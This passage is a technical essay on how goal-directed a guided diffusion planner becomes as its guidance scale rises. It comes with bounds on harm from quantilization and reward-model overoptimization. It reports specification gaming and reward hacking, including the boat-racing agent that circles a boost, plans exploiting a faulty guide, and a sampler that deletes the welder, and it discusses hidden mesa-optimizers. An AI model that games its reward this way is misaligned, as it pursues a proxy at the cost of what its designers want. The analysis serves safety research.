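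| β | Probability of the better action | Gain over chance (nats per choice) | Choices needed for 3 nats |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0 | no number is enough |
| 0.1 | 52% | 0.0012 | about 2,400 |
| 0.5 | 62% | 0.03 | about 99 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.11 | about 27 |
| 3 | 95% | 0.50 | about 6 |
| ∞ | 100% | 0.69 | about 5 |

The gain is a smooth function of β. When β is small, the gain is roughly β²/8, so halving β quadruples the number of choices needed. The observer chooses the threshold of 3 nats, which is not a property of the planner. At β = 1, an observer with a threshold of 1 nat would need 9 choices, and one with a threshold of 10 nats would need 90.

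Like the KL divergence, the score doesn't depend on the units of reward, but it does depend on how hard the task is. MacDermott and colleagues computed the score of optimal policies in a small grid world with a cliff, and found that it fell from 37.8 when the goal was one square to 18.9 when the goal was four. More policies do well on an easy task, so success is weaker evidence that a policy is pursuing the goal.

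### What counts as not pursuing a goal

A system that isn't pursuing a goal might be choosing at random, or it might be acting from habit. *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) compares two explanations of a trajectory. A device maps what it observes directly to an action, as in "turn right at a wall". An agent has a goal and usually takes the best action toward it. The paper gives the two explanations equal prior probability and uses Bayes' rule to update on the trajectory.

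They tested this in a grid world with four coloured balloons as possible goals. A system that ran in circles or followed the walls was classified as a device. One that headed straight for a balloon was classified as an agent, as was one that took 66 steps to reach a balloon 36 steps away. A system that switched to a different balloon partway was also classified as an agent, provided the calculation allowed for occasional changes of goal.

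In the two-action example, this comparison gives no answer at all. If the planner makes T choices and picks the better action k times, both explanations give the record the same probability:

k!·(T − k)! / (T + 1)!

The odds stay even at every β, however long the observer watches, because "it wants the higher return" and "it tends to pick the first action" predict the same behaviour. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) raises this problem for Orseau and colleagues' approach. If a system has only a few possible behaviours, a description of its goal can't be much shorter than a description of its behaviour.

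A goal helps more when the better action changes with the situation. Suppose the planner faces ten different situations five times each. The device explanation has to learn ten separate habits, while the agent explanation only has to learn how reliably the planner pursues one known goal. The same formulas then give the agent explanation this average lead after 50 choices:

| β | Lead with one situation (nats) | Lead with ten situations (nats) |
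|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1.4 |
| 1 | 0 | 2.8 |
| 3 | 0 | 9.8 |
| ∞ | 0 | 14.0 |

Even purely random choices slightly favour the agent explanation here, because it has fewer quantities to estimate. In Orseau and colleagues' grid world, the same method instead gave a probability of 0.92 that random behaviour came from a device. The method could therefore weakly favour either explanation for a planner that pursued no goal.

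The learned prior complicates matters further. MacDermott and colleagues measure from uniform choice, but a planner's prior is rarely uniform. Treat the three-trajectory example, with returns 0, 1 and 2 and prior probabilities 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01, as one choice among three options:

| β | Gain over uniform choice (nats) | Direction | KL from the prior (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.74 | toward low return | 0 |
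| 1 | 0.38 | toward low return | 0.12 |
| 2 | 0.02 | toward low return | 0.92 |
| 3 | 0.17 | toward high return | 2.49 |
| 5 | 0.86 | toward high return | 4.22 |

The unguided planner (β = 0) scores 0.74 nats because it consistently picks the worst trajectory. MacDermott and colleagues deliberately count avoiding a goal as goal-directed, since consistent failure is no more likely to be an accident than consistent success, but they note that one could give such scores a minus sign instead. With or without the sign, the planner looks least goal-directed near β = 2.25, not at β = 0. If the demonstrators already favour high return, the score is positive at β = 0 and rises as β increases.

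If we measure from the prior instead, the minimum is zero for every task. The KL column then gives the evidence per plan that something is pushing the planner away from its recordings and toward return. At β = 1, an observer who knew the prior would need about 24 plans to collect 3 nats, and at β = 3 two plans would usually be enough. But this evidence covers only what guidance adds, not any goal the planner learned from its data.

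An observer also has to limit which goals to consider. Every distribution is exactly soft-optimal, with β = 1, for a utility equal to its own log probability, so one could always conclude that an unguided planner has the goal of making plans that look like the recordings. MacDermott and colleagues avoid this by choosing in advance which variables a goal may refer to. They recommend outcomes, because any deterministic policy is maximally goal-directed toward its own actions.

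When outcomes are random, the score can point in the wrong direction. In the gamble from the section on random environments, the trajectory tilt at β = 2 picks the sure payment only 8 per cent of the time, although the sure payment is worth more on average. Measured against expected reward, the planner therefore scores 0.41 nats in the direction of low reward. If other utility functions are allowed, a better explanation is that the planner puts a very high value on the big prize.

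### Changing what the actions do

A system can also be predictable by accident. A rock of the right size to block a pipe behaves as if it were trying to stop the water. Kenton and colleagues define an agent as a system that would adopt a different policy if the consequences of its actions changed. The rock doesn't qualify, because it would stay the same if the pipe were widened. Their example of an agent is a mouse on ice that usually moves the way it chooses but sometimes slips in the opposite direction. If it began to slip more often than not, and had learned of the change, it would set off away from the cheese in order to reach it.

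Simple machines such as thermostats fail this test, because a thermostat would carry on as before if someone altered the heater so that it cooled the room. A reinforcement-learning policy also fails once its weights stop changing. But the designers would have built the thermostat differently if they had known the heater would cool the room, and training in a changed environment would have produced a different policy. Kenton and colleagues therefore count the thermostat together with its designers as an agent, and the policy together with its training as another.

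To apply the test to a planner, suppose a technician swaps the wires in a robot's steering, so the command "right" now turns it left. Passing the pillar on the right still earns 1 and passing it on the left earns 0. The table shows how often the planner issues the command "right".

| Planner | Before the swap | After the swap, same networks | After a new log and retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| β = 0, random log | 50% | 50% | 50% |
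| β = 2, random log | 88% | 88% | 12% |
| β = 0, log from demonstrators who go right 88% of the time | 88% | 88% | 12% |

With fixed networks, no setting of the scale lets the planner adapt, because the link between commands and movements is part of the learned prior. At β = 2 the robot now goes the wrong way 88 per cent of the time. Replanning updates the robot's position, but every new plan repeats the same steering mistake. After retraining, the guided planner adapts, while the unguided planner adapts only if the demonstrators did so first, by copying them. So if training counts as part of the planner, a scale of zero is a special setting as long as no demonstrator in the log was pursuing the return.

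The case for zero looks stronger if the experimenter keeps the guidance scale β fixed and changes the return. If an engineer replaces the guide with one that rewards passing on the left, the plans change at any β above zero but not at zero. No other value of β marks such a clean difference. Flipping the sign of β steers plans toward low returns, except at zero, where it has no effect.

But Kenton and colleagues' formal definition also requires the response to the return to disappear when the system's actions no longer affect anything. If the technician disconnects the motors, a planner with fixed networks still makes different plans for different guides, so it fails the test at every setting. If the engineer also collects new recordings with the motors disconnected and retrains the planner on them, its plans show no connection between commands and outcomes. The guide then no longer favors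 one command over another, so the retrained system passes.

Behaviour also does not jump at β = 0. Raising one plan's return by δ raises its log-odds against any other plan by βδ, which goes smoothly to zero as β does. At β = 0.001 in the two-action example, an observer would need about 24 million choices to collect 3 nats of evidence distinguishing this planner from an unguided one, even though the definition separates the two sharply.

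MacDermott and colleagues prefer to treat agency as a matter of degree, rather than give a yes-or-no verdict as Kenton and colleagues do. They also object that the verdict can depend on how the modeller labels the variables. Kenton and colleagues separate ordinary variables, such as where the mouse goes, from mechanisms, such as how slippery the ice is. MacDermott and colleagues show that essentially the same model of a mouse contains an agent only if it includes the mechanism variables. They concede that interventions may reveal something their own score misses. A goal that predicts behaviour well under the observed conditions may predict it badly under new ones, and only changing the environment would show this.

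### Searching for good plans

Hubinger and colleagues define an optimizer as a system that internally searches through possible outputs, plans or strategies for ones that score high on an objective it explicitly represents. Planning algorithms count as optimizers by this definition, but a bottle cap doesn't, even though it keeps water in the bottle very well. The person who designed the cap did the optimizing.

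A guided planner fits the definition fairly well. It searches over arrays of states and actions, the guide represents the objective, and each denoising step shifts the array toward a higher predicted return. At a scale of zero, deleting the guide would not change the plans.

A guidance scale just above zero is harder to classify. The planner draws from almost the same distribution as it does at zero, with a tiny correction at each step, and the definition sets no threshold for how strongly a system must favour high scores to count as searching for them. The threshold is clearer when the planner instead picks the best of n unguided plans. It has nothing to compare until n = 2, when it scores both plans and discards the worse one, which moves it 0.19 nats from the prior. Search therefore begins at n = 2, but this method has a definite starting point only because n is a whole number.

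A guidance scale of zero also doesn't rule out search. Hubinger and colleagues point out that training can produce a neural network that runs its own search, which they call a mesa-optimizer. Diffuser's block-stacking model learned from a conventional planning program, so it might have learned some of that program's method, or only what finished towers look like. We can't tell which from the towers alone. If the denoising network does search, setting the scale to zero won't stop it, because the scale multiplies only the guide's gradient.

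Search may not be the right criterion. Hubinger and colleagues assume that search gives a system coherent objectives, but they admit in a footnote that it is unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient. Orseau and colleagues offer a counterexample of sorts in the policy network of AlphaGo, the Go-playing program, which plays at a high level without looking ahead. "It wants to win" is a short and useful description of the network, while its weights are a long list of apparently arbitrary numbers.

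### Coming back to a target

Flint's *The ground of optimization* (2020) defines an optimizing system as one that tends to move toward a small set of target configurations from a much wider range of starting points, even if something disturbs it on the way. One example is a program that finds the square root of two by repeatedly correcting a guess. If someone overwrites the guess while the program is running, it still arrives at about 1.414. Most programs would crash or give a wrong answer after such a change.

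Denoising has some of this robustness at every guidance scale. If someone alters a plan early in denoising, the remaining steps pull it back toward a plausible plan, similar to those in the recordings. This does not establish whether the robot's behaviour in the world is also robust.

Suppose a robot moves along a straight track of 100 cells with a charging station at one end. It replans after every step, and each step takes it one cell toward the station or away from it. The prior makes these moves equally likely, and a move toward the station has a reward 1 higher than a move away. If the robot moves into the wall at either end, it stays where it is.

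| β | Share of time at the station | Average steps to return after a push of ten cells |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 1,890 |
| 0.1 | 10% | 200 |
| 1 | 63% | 22 |
| 3 | 95% | 11 |

At β = 0 the robot eventually gets back to the station, but only by wandering. As β rises, the station gradually becomes a target that the robot returns to after a disturbance. Flint also treats this as a matter of degree. A ball in a valley rolls to the bottom from many starting positions but can't get past a barrier. If we add a robot whose goal is to get the ball to the bottom, the whole system can withstand many more kinds of disturbance.

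The replanning loop matters just as much as β in this example. Suppose a planner with a very high β starts 20 cells from the station, makes one plan of 20 moves and carries it out without checking the robot's position again. If someone pushes the robot back ten cells along the way, it stops ten cells short. The high β made the planner strongly favor high-return plans, but without replanning it can't correct for the push.

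This supports the view that the planner's agency comes from the loop and that the scale only adjusts it. The loop observes, plans, acts and observes again at every setting. It can also pursue a target without any guidance toward return, as in Diffuser's maze experiments, where changing the goal location written into the plan sends the robot somewhere else. Flint calls this property retargetability, meaning that a very small change gives a system a different target. Unlike a ball in a valley, a robot that carries a vase to a chosen spot has this property, because altering a few numbers in its memory changes the spot.

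The opposing view is that a planner with a loop but no target only imitates. The robot on the track observes and replans as often at β = 0 as at β = 3, but at β = 0 it uses each observation only to start its next random move from the right cell. A loop lets a planner correct its course, but the correct course has to be set by something else, such as the guide, a goal state written into the plan, or the habits of skilled demonstrators. The guidance scale controls only the guide. A planner can therefore return reliably to a target with the scale at zero, while one without a loop can fail to return even at the maximum scale.

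Dennett's view resembles Flint's. Lancaster University's *The intentional stance* reproduces a passage in which Dennett says that the patterns we describe with beliefs and desires persist despite physical disturbances. We can predict that a person will get home for dinner even if we don't know which route they will take. Likewise, an observer of the robot at β = 3 could predict that it will be at the station most of the time without knowing when the next push will come.

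### Degrees, frames and thresholds

Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) argue in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* that whether a system is an agent can only be judged relative to a frame of reference. They start from a definition of an agent as a system that is separate from its surroundings, is the source of its own actions, has a goal, and adapts what it does to pursue it. Each of these four conditions, they argue, depends on a prior choice that the system doesn't determine. A guided planner is a good example of this.

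| Condition | One possible choice | Another possible choice |
|---|---|---|
| Separate from its surroundings | The planner is the denoising network alone | The planner includes the guide and the replanning loop |
| Source of its actions | The random noise belongs to the planner | The noise is an input from outside |
| Has a goal | High return | Plans that resemble the recordings |
| Adapts | Different actions in different states count | Only a change of policy counts |

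A larger guidance scale can mean more agency or less, depending on whether we count the guide as part of the planner. If we do, a larger scale makes the planner pursue its goal harder. If the planner is only the denoising network, the guide is part of its surroundings, and a larger scale means that something outside the planner determines more of its output.

Abel and colleagues present this as a philosophical argument and say that a formal definition of frames and a proof are still to come. They also leave open which frames are reasonable, though they suggest that one could choose frames by how well they predict or explain. Still, although the answer depends on the frame, it is a matter of fact once someone has chosen one. With an even chance as the baseline, a planner in the two-action example at β = 1 supplies 0.11 nats per choice, and two observers who disagree about that number can't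 both be right. Dennett similarly calls belief an objective phenomenon that only someone who adopts the intentional stance can detect. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) goes further and denies that anyone can measure goal-directedness objectively.

*The Term 'Agent' Has Been Diluted Beyond Utility and Requires Redefinition* (2025) traces the idea that agency comes in degrees to a 1995 paper by Wooldridge and Jennings, who distinguished weak and strong notions of an agent. A weak agent acts on its own, communicates with other agents, responds to its surroundings and takes the initiative toward goals. A strong agent also has mental states such as knowledge, belief and intention. The replanning loop makes a planner responsive at every guidance scale, and guidance can add initiative toward the return. But no value of s lets a planner like Diffuser communicate with other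 agents, so it doesn't meet even the weak definition.

Bennett's *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally* gives the best reason to draw a line all the same. An animal looks for food in many ways, in response to many sights and smells. Bennett doubts that physiology would reveal anything common to these behaviours and absent from the animal's other behaviour. The goal unifies them, and so explains something that the mechanism doesn't. A thermostat closes the same switch for the same reason every time, so saying that it wants something adds nothing to the explanation. This difference in kind would exclude thermostats without excluding animals.

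The ten-situation example makes the argument attractive, because the goal explained nothing that a habit didn't with one situation but was up to 14 nats ahead with ten. However, Bennett's line between thermostats and animals doesn't correspond to any value of β. A planner that faces one simple choice falls on the thermostat's side even at infinite β, while one that reaches high return by many different routes might fall on the animal's side at a moderate β.

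Bennett's condition also seems, awkwardly, to put guided planners with the thermostat, because a single mechanism, the gradient of the guide, is responsible every time such a planner departs from its prior toward higher return. An unguided planner trained on skilled demonstrators might be on the animal's side, because no single part of it corresponds to a goal. Hubinger and colleagues' definition gives nearly the opposite result, because it requires an explicit objective. A defender of Bennett could reply that the guide is a simple mechanism only in name, since it is a network with a great many weights. The short way to say what those weights do together is that they predict return, which already describes the mechanism by its purpose.

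According to *The Intentional Stance* (2014), a blog post critical of Dennett's approach, Dennett holds that there is no "magic moment" at which a system becomes complex enough to be a real rational agent. A small calculation supports this view. Suppose an observer needs 10 nats to specify a goal, because there were many to choose from, and the goal is worth naming only if it improves the predictions by more than that. In the two-action example, with chance as the alternative, the threshold on β is then about 0.94 after 100 choices and about 0.09 after 10,000. A planner with fixed settings would therefore cross the threshold just because someone watched it for longer.

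### Measurements from 2025 and 2026

Recent work on measuring goal-directedness mostly studies language models, but its methods suggest what an engineer could measure in a planner. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) separates a system's abilities from how fully it uses them. It compares the system's return on a task with the return it could have achieved by using its abilities fully. A score of 1 means full use, 0 means no better than random, and a negative score means worse than random. In the paper's block-stacking tasks, a model that measures blocks badly won't build the tallest tower, but it can still score 1 if it makes the best use of the measurements it has.

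This distinction suits the guidance scale because lowering the scale makes the planner use the guide less but leaves both networks unchanged. In the two-action example with a perfect guide, the score is 0 at β = 0, 0.46 at β = 1 and 0.91 at β = 3. With a poor guide, the engineer would first have to determine how much return the guide's information makes possible. The score could then fall as the scale rises, if strong guidance pushes plans into regions where the denoising network works badly. Frans and colleagues' guided policies did worse on some tasks at higher guidance weights, and on this measure such a policy becomes less goal-directed as the weight increases.

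The choice of baseline matters here too, mainly for the unguided planner, which only imitates. In the three-trajectory example, choosing at random earns 1 on average and the best choice earns 2. The unguided planner earns 0.11, so it scores −0.89, which would count as anti-goal-directed in the paper's terms. At β = 5 the score is 0.94. If the engineer uses the prior as the random baseline instead, the unguided planner scores 0 and the planner at β = 5 scores 0.97.

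*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) evaluates a language-model agent in a grid world that the agent can see in full, and adds environments with several goals to test how it handles goals that are implicit or only useful as a means to something else. It also probes the model's internal representations, on the grounds that goal-directedness arises from beliefs, planning and action selection together.

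Some of that information is easier to get from a trajectory planner, because its output lists the predicted states. An engineer can read a half-denoised plan and see when the path becomes fixed to one side of the pillar. The denoising network's internal representations would still need probing. One useful experiment would be to run the block-stacking planner with the scale at zero and probe the network for a representation of the finished tower before the tower appears in the plan. If the probe found one, the goal must have come from the demonstrations, because the guide contributes nothing at that setting.

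## How much protection does a low setting give?

If harmful plans are rare under the prior, a low inverse temperature β can keep them rare even when the return function is badly wrong. This protection weakens exponentially as β rises. It is a property of the ideal tilted distribution, so a real planner with a low guidance scale may not have it.

### Why people worry about maximizers

An objective rarely includes everything its designer cares about. *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) describes a program that learned to play a boat-racing game. It got its best score by going in a small circle and hitting the same boost repeatedly, and it never finished the race.

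Failures like this are harmless in a game, but Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) argue in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* that they tend to become catastrophic when a capable enough system pursues a fixed objective about outcomes in a complex world. A humanoid robot with an untrained network falls over. A superintelligent robot that maximized some arbitrary function of its camera images might rearrange the world to get images that score highly. Under their conditions, random or simple behaviour is safe, and limiting the system's capabilities by the right amount both avoids catastrophe and gives good results.

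*A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026), by the same researchers, separates disasters from ordinary mistakes by comparing a system's performance with two reference values. The first is the value of the future if nobody deploys the system. The second, usually far lower, is the value of a course of events unrelated to what people want. A robot that knocks over a vase falls slightly below the first value. Performance becomes catastrophic as it drops toward the second, a loss that amounts to undoing the benefits of past human activity.

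Staying near the imitation end appeals to people with this worry because demonstrators' habits reflect much that the return function leaves out. If no demonstrator ever drove a robot through a glass door, the prior makes such plans rare, even if the return function has no penalty for breaking glass.

### A bound on rare events

Let A be any set of plans, and let ε be its probability under the prior. Its probability under the tilted distribution is the prior average of exp(βR), counting only plans in A, divided by Z, the average over all plans. The numerator is at most ε·exp(βR_max), and Z is at least exp(βR_min). Therefore

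q_β(A) ≤ ε·exp(β(R_max − R_min))

Suppose harmful plans have a prior probability of one in a million and returns lie between 0 and 1:

| β | Upper limit on the probability of a harmful plan |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.000001 |
| 1 | 0.0000027 |
| 5 | 0.00015 |
| 10 | 0.022 |
| 13.8 | 1 |

Beyond β ≈ 13.8, the natural logarithm of a million, the limit exceeds 1 and so provides no guarantee. The formula does not overstate the risk by much in the worst case, where every harmful plan has a return of 1 and every other plan has a return of 0. Harmful plans then make up 2.2 per cent of the total at β = 10 and half of it at 13.8.

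An engineer who wants to keep the probability below δ can turn the formula round:

β ≤ ln(δ/ε) / (R_max − R_min)

For δ = 0.0001 in this example, β can be at most 4.6. If the reward at each step of a 32-step plan can be anywhere between 0 and 1, the range of returns is 32 and the limit on β falls to 0.14.

The bound applies to whatever function is in the exponent, so it holds for a learned estimate, however wrong, as long as R_max and R_min are the limits of that estimate. An engineer can enforce those limits by clipping the estimate, without knowing which plans are harmful.

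No plan's probability can rise by more than a factor of exp(βR_max)/Z, which is a tighter bound than the one that replaces Z with its lower limit. If returns under the prior are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the tighter bound is 10 at β = 10, compared with 22,000 for the looser one. High returns are common under such a prior, so the tilt doesn't have to amplify any of them much.

### Taylor's quantilizer

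Jessica Taylor proposed a different compromise between imitation and maximization in 2015. A quantilizer ranks the actions in a base distribution by expected utility and picks one at random from the top fraction f. *New paper* (2015), an announcement from the AI safety organization Machine Intelligence Research Institute, suggests basing the distribution on the actions a human would be likely to take. The quantilizer imitates the base distribution when f = 1 and picks the best action in its support as f approaches 0.

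Keeping a fraction f of the distribution and rescaling it multiplies each surviving action's probability by at most 1/f. An event with prior probability ε therefore has probability at most ε/f. Expected harm also grows by at most a factor of 1/f, for any measure of harm that is never negative, including measures nobody has thought of. If f is 0.1, the expected harm is at most ten times that of imitation.

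The quantilizer's guarantee depends only on the order of the returns, not their size. Suppose an error in the return estimate gives a one-in-a-million plan a return of 10, while all other plans score between 0 and 1. At β = 2, sampling from the tilted distribution produces that plan at least 98 per cent of the time. A quantilizer with f = 0.1 produces it at most once in 100,000 draws. When the range of returns is known, the tilt's general bound is stronger than the quantilizer's if exp(β(R_max − R_min)) is less than 1/f. With a range of 1 and f = 0.1, this means β below 2.3. If returns have no upper limit, only the quantilizer has a guarantee.

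A quantilizer also gets the highest mean return for a given limit on how much any plan's probability can rise, because it raises the best plans to that limit and drops the rest. The tilt gets the highest mean return for a given limit on KL divergence from the prior. That limit applies to the average log ratio of new to prior probability, not the maximum. If returns under the prior are spread evenly between 0 and 1, a quantilizer with f = 0.1 has a KL divergence of 2.3 nats and a mean return of 0.95. A tilt with the same divergence has a mean return of 0.96, but it multiplies the probability of the best plans by about 27, compared with 10 for the quantilizer.

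Both methods get their protection from sampling. Carey points out that a system can combine imitation and optimization and still have no limit on its losses. For example, a system that always picks the plan with the highest weighted sum of return and log prior probability puts all its probability on that plan, however rare it was among the demonstrations.

### What the demonstrations have to get right

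Both guarantees are limited by the quality of the prior. A tenfold increase in risk is acceptable only if the risk was small to begin with, and a planner trained on careless driving starts with a large risk.

Carey makes this assumption precise by adding a hidden reward to the visible one. A designer may forget to mention some kinds of harm, but the demonstrations should not contain much of them. If the hidden loss averages k under the prior and no plan's probability rises by more than a factor c, the hidden loss can average at most ck. The true return is then at least the mean visible return minus ck. Take the evenly spread returns again, with k = 0.01:

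| Setting | Largest factor c | Mean visible return | Guaranteed true return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | 1 | 0.50 | 0.49 |
| Tilt, β = 10 | 10 | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| Quantilizer, f = 0.1 | 10 | 0.95 | 0.85 |
| Tilt, β = 100 | 100 | 0.99 | −0.01 |
| Quantilizer, f = 0.01 | 100 | 0.995 | −0.005 |

The best guarantee comes from a moderate setting, which is β = 10 for the tilt and f ≈ 0.14 for the quantilizer. Optimizing harder than this adds almost nothing to the visible return but multiplies the possible hidden loss.

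The result assumes that the hidden part is a loss. Carey proves that if unmeasured effects can be arbitrarily good as well as arbitrarily bad, only exact imitation has any guarantee. The demonstrators' good and bad side effects might cancel on average, and even a slight reweighting could keep the bad ones and lose the good ones. If hidden losses have a known maximum but hidden benefits don't, the best guarantee comes from either pure imitation or pure optimization. According to the forum post *when to use quantilization*, unlimited effects in both directions are the right model for a fully general, autonomous task, because actions can have complex consequences far into the future. A robot arm stacking blocks in a closed cell seems closer to the case that favours a moderate setting.

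Carey also tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks with deliberately flawed rewards. In one, a hopping robot was rewarded for leaning forward, although its true performance depended on how far and how long it hopped. On all three tasks, reinforcement learning earned high visible reward but low true performance, and the quantilizers beat it. Compared with imitation, the quantilizer with f = 0.01 was clearly better on the hopping task, but the quantilizers were somewhat worse on the other two. One of those was a pinball game, the only task covered by the theoretical guarantee. The quantilizers were networks trained on the best demonstrations, so they only approximated the distribution in the theorem.

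### When the predicted return is wrong

The rare-event bound limits harm but doesn't promise any improvement. Whether a higher β helps depends on how well predicted return tracks true return among the plans it favours. Suppose the prior contains ordinary plans, good plans and a few that exploit a mistake in the guide:

| Kind of plan | Prior probability | Predicted return | True return |
|---|---|---|---|
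| Ordinary | 0.9000 | 0 | 0 |
| Good | 0.0999 | 1 | 1 |
| Exploit | 0.0001 | 2 | −10 |

Tilting toward the predicted return has these effects:

| β | Mean predicted return | Mean true return | Share of exploits | KL from prior (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.01% | 0 |
| 2 | 0.46 | 0.42 | 0.3% | 0.41 |
| 3 | 0.71 | 0.54 | 1.4% | 1.04 |
| 4 | 0.91 | 0.37 | 4.5% | 1.74 |
| 5 | 1.07 | −0.40 | 12.3% | 2.48 |

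True return peaks near β = 3 and then collapses, while predicted return keeps rising, so an engineer who saw only the guide's predictions would have no reason to stop increasing β.

Gao and colleagues measured a similar curve in language models in 2022. They used a large reward model in place of human judges and trained smaller models to predict its scores. They then optimized against the smaller models and tracked the large model's score. With d as the square root of the KL divergence, two formulas fitted the results:

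best-of-n: score = d·(a − b·d)

reinforcement learning: score = d·(a − b·log d)

The constants a and b differ between the methods and depend on the quality of the smaller reward model. The best-of-n formula peaks at d = a/(2b) and returns to zero at twice that distance, where the KL divergence is four times as large. Gao and colleagues chose this formula based on experiments with n up to 1,000, and it then correctly predicted results up to n = 60,000.

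*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) later found the same pattern in methods that train a language model directly on preferences, with no separate reward model. It reported that the reinforcement-learning formula also fits how often these models' answers win comparisons judged by GPT-4.

How far one can safely go depends on the data behind the reward model. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, prove an upper limit on the gain in true reward for a simplified model:

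gain ≤ σ·√(2·min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)})

Here σ is the spread of true rewards, K is the permitted KL divergence, M is the number of human comparisons, and p is the share of all possible responses that suit a given prompt. M comparisons give information about at most 2M responses, so the system can do no better than pick the best of those. Once K passes the logarithm, moving further from the prior can't raise the limit. With p = 1, that threshold is 7.1 nats for 600 comparisons and 13.3 nats for 300,000, so 500 times as much data raises it by only about 6 nats.

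In their experiments on language models, the best true reward grew about as slowly as predicted for both best-of-n and exponential tilting. For the smallest reward models, a plain logarithm of M fitted about as well as its square root. The figures in nats don't carry over to trajectory planners, because the theory treats the rewards of different responses as independent, whereas similar plans tend to earn similar returns. But a guide trained on less logged data probably still supports a smaller departure from the prior.

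### Heavy-tailed errors

A small KL divergence doesn't guarantee a small effect on rare plans. An error is heavy-tailed if the probability of a very large value falls more slowly than any exponential. Suppose the predicted return has this kind of tail and exceeds t with probability 1/t³. Plans scoring above 1,000 have a prior probability of one in a billion. A planner that produced them one time in a thousand would raise its mean predicted return by about 1.5 and diverge from the prior by only 0.013 nats. Producing plans that score above a million one time in a million gives the same gain with a divergence of 0.00003 nats. If the probability fell as e^(−t) instead, producing either group of plans that often would require a divergence of about 1 nat.

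Kwa and colleagues use this construction in their proof that predicted return can rise without any gain in true return. It makes the one-in-a-billion plans a million times more likely, so the KL divergence stays small even though possibly hazardous plans have become far more common. Clipping the scores can prevent this but can also introduce a new error. In their example, a stock-trading system would no longer distinguish between huge losses of different sizes.

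They also prove that if the errors are light-tailed and independent of the true return, and the true return has no upper limit, weakening the penalty raises the mean true return without limit. Without independence, this can fail. In one of their examples, errors occur only among plans of middling quality, so very high scores come almost entirely from those plans and stronger selection can't reach the excellent ones. The reward models they tested looked light-tailed, and they suggest that some dependence of this kind explains why Gao and colleagues still saw true reward fall.

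A moderate β is therefore most likely to help when the guide ranks ordinary plans well and its serious mistakes involve plans that are very rare under the prior. The good plans then become common at a lower β than the exploits do, as in the table. If good plans are as rare as exploits, no setting of β makes the good plans common while keeping the exploits rare.

### What a working planner would need

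Practical samplers don't draw from the tilted distribution, and many concentrate too strongly on high predicted return. Dandapanthula and Boffi had an image generator produce a scene with a welder and rewarded it for making one region brighter than the rest. Ordinary guidance achieved this by removing the welder. The rare-event bound therefore isn't guaranteed to hold for such a sampler if the guidance scale s replaces β.

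A small overall sampling error does not guarantee that rare events stay rare either. The inequality in Lu's lecture notes allows a KL error of 0.0002 nats to change an event's probability by up to 0.01. That is negligible for a common event but could make a one-in-a-million event ten thousand times more likely. Using the inequality to show that a one-in-a-million event stays about that rare would require a KL error of around 10⁻¹², which no learned model is likely to achieve.

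Choosing among unguided plans avoids the problem. If a planner draws 100 plans and picks one at random from the 10 with the highest predicted returns, no event becomes more than ten times as likely as it is in a single unguided draw. This limit holds however bad the guide is, and it applies to the distribution that the sampler actually produces.

A guided planner that adds fresh noise can have a guarantee too, if it limits the guidance during each run. The planner can keep a running total of each step's divergence from unguided sampling, ½·s²·∇Jᵀ Σ ∇J, and switch the guide off before the total exceeds a limit C. Comparing the guided and unguided probabilities of a whole denoising run then gives, for C below ln(1/ε),

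P(A) ≤ exp(−(√ln(1/ε) − √C)²)

Limiting only the average of the total over many runs is much weaker, because a few runs could receive nearly all the guidance. For an event with an unguided probability of one in a million:

| Limit (nats) | Highest probability if only the average is limited | Highest probability if every run is limited |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.2% | 0.001% |
| 1 | 9.5% | 0.06% |
| 5 | 41% | 11% |

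Replanning adds to the risk because every new plan is another draw. At β = 5, a plan drawn from the exact tilt is harmful with probability 0.00015. Over 1,000 plans, the chance of at least one harmful plan could reach about 14 per cent, compared with 0.1 per cent for imitation.

Protection is weaker against harm that builds up over several plans. Suppose demonstrators move a robot left or right on a table, one centimetre at a time and equally often, and the edge is 20 centimetres to the right. Twenty moves to the right in a row have a prior probability of about one in a million. If the guide gives each move to the right 1 more point and the planner chooses every move separately at β = 5, the robot goes straight over the edge 87 per cent of the time, even though no single move has become twice as likely. MIRI also reports Taylor's finding that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated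 games. The limit C must therefore apply to the whole episode, with the running total carried over from one plan to the next. A limit of 1 nat over 1,000 plans leaves an average of 0.001 nats for each.

The engineer would also have to measure ε, the probability of harm when the planner runs for a whole episode without guidance. The demonstrators' safety record isn't enough, because the model may join safe movements into dangerous ones. About three million episodes without harm would show, with 95 per cent confidence, that ε is below one in a million. Running that many is feasible in a fast simulator but not on a physical robot, and the result would cover only harms that the simulator reproduces and the engineer knows to count.
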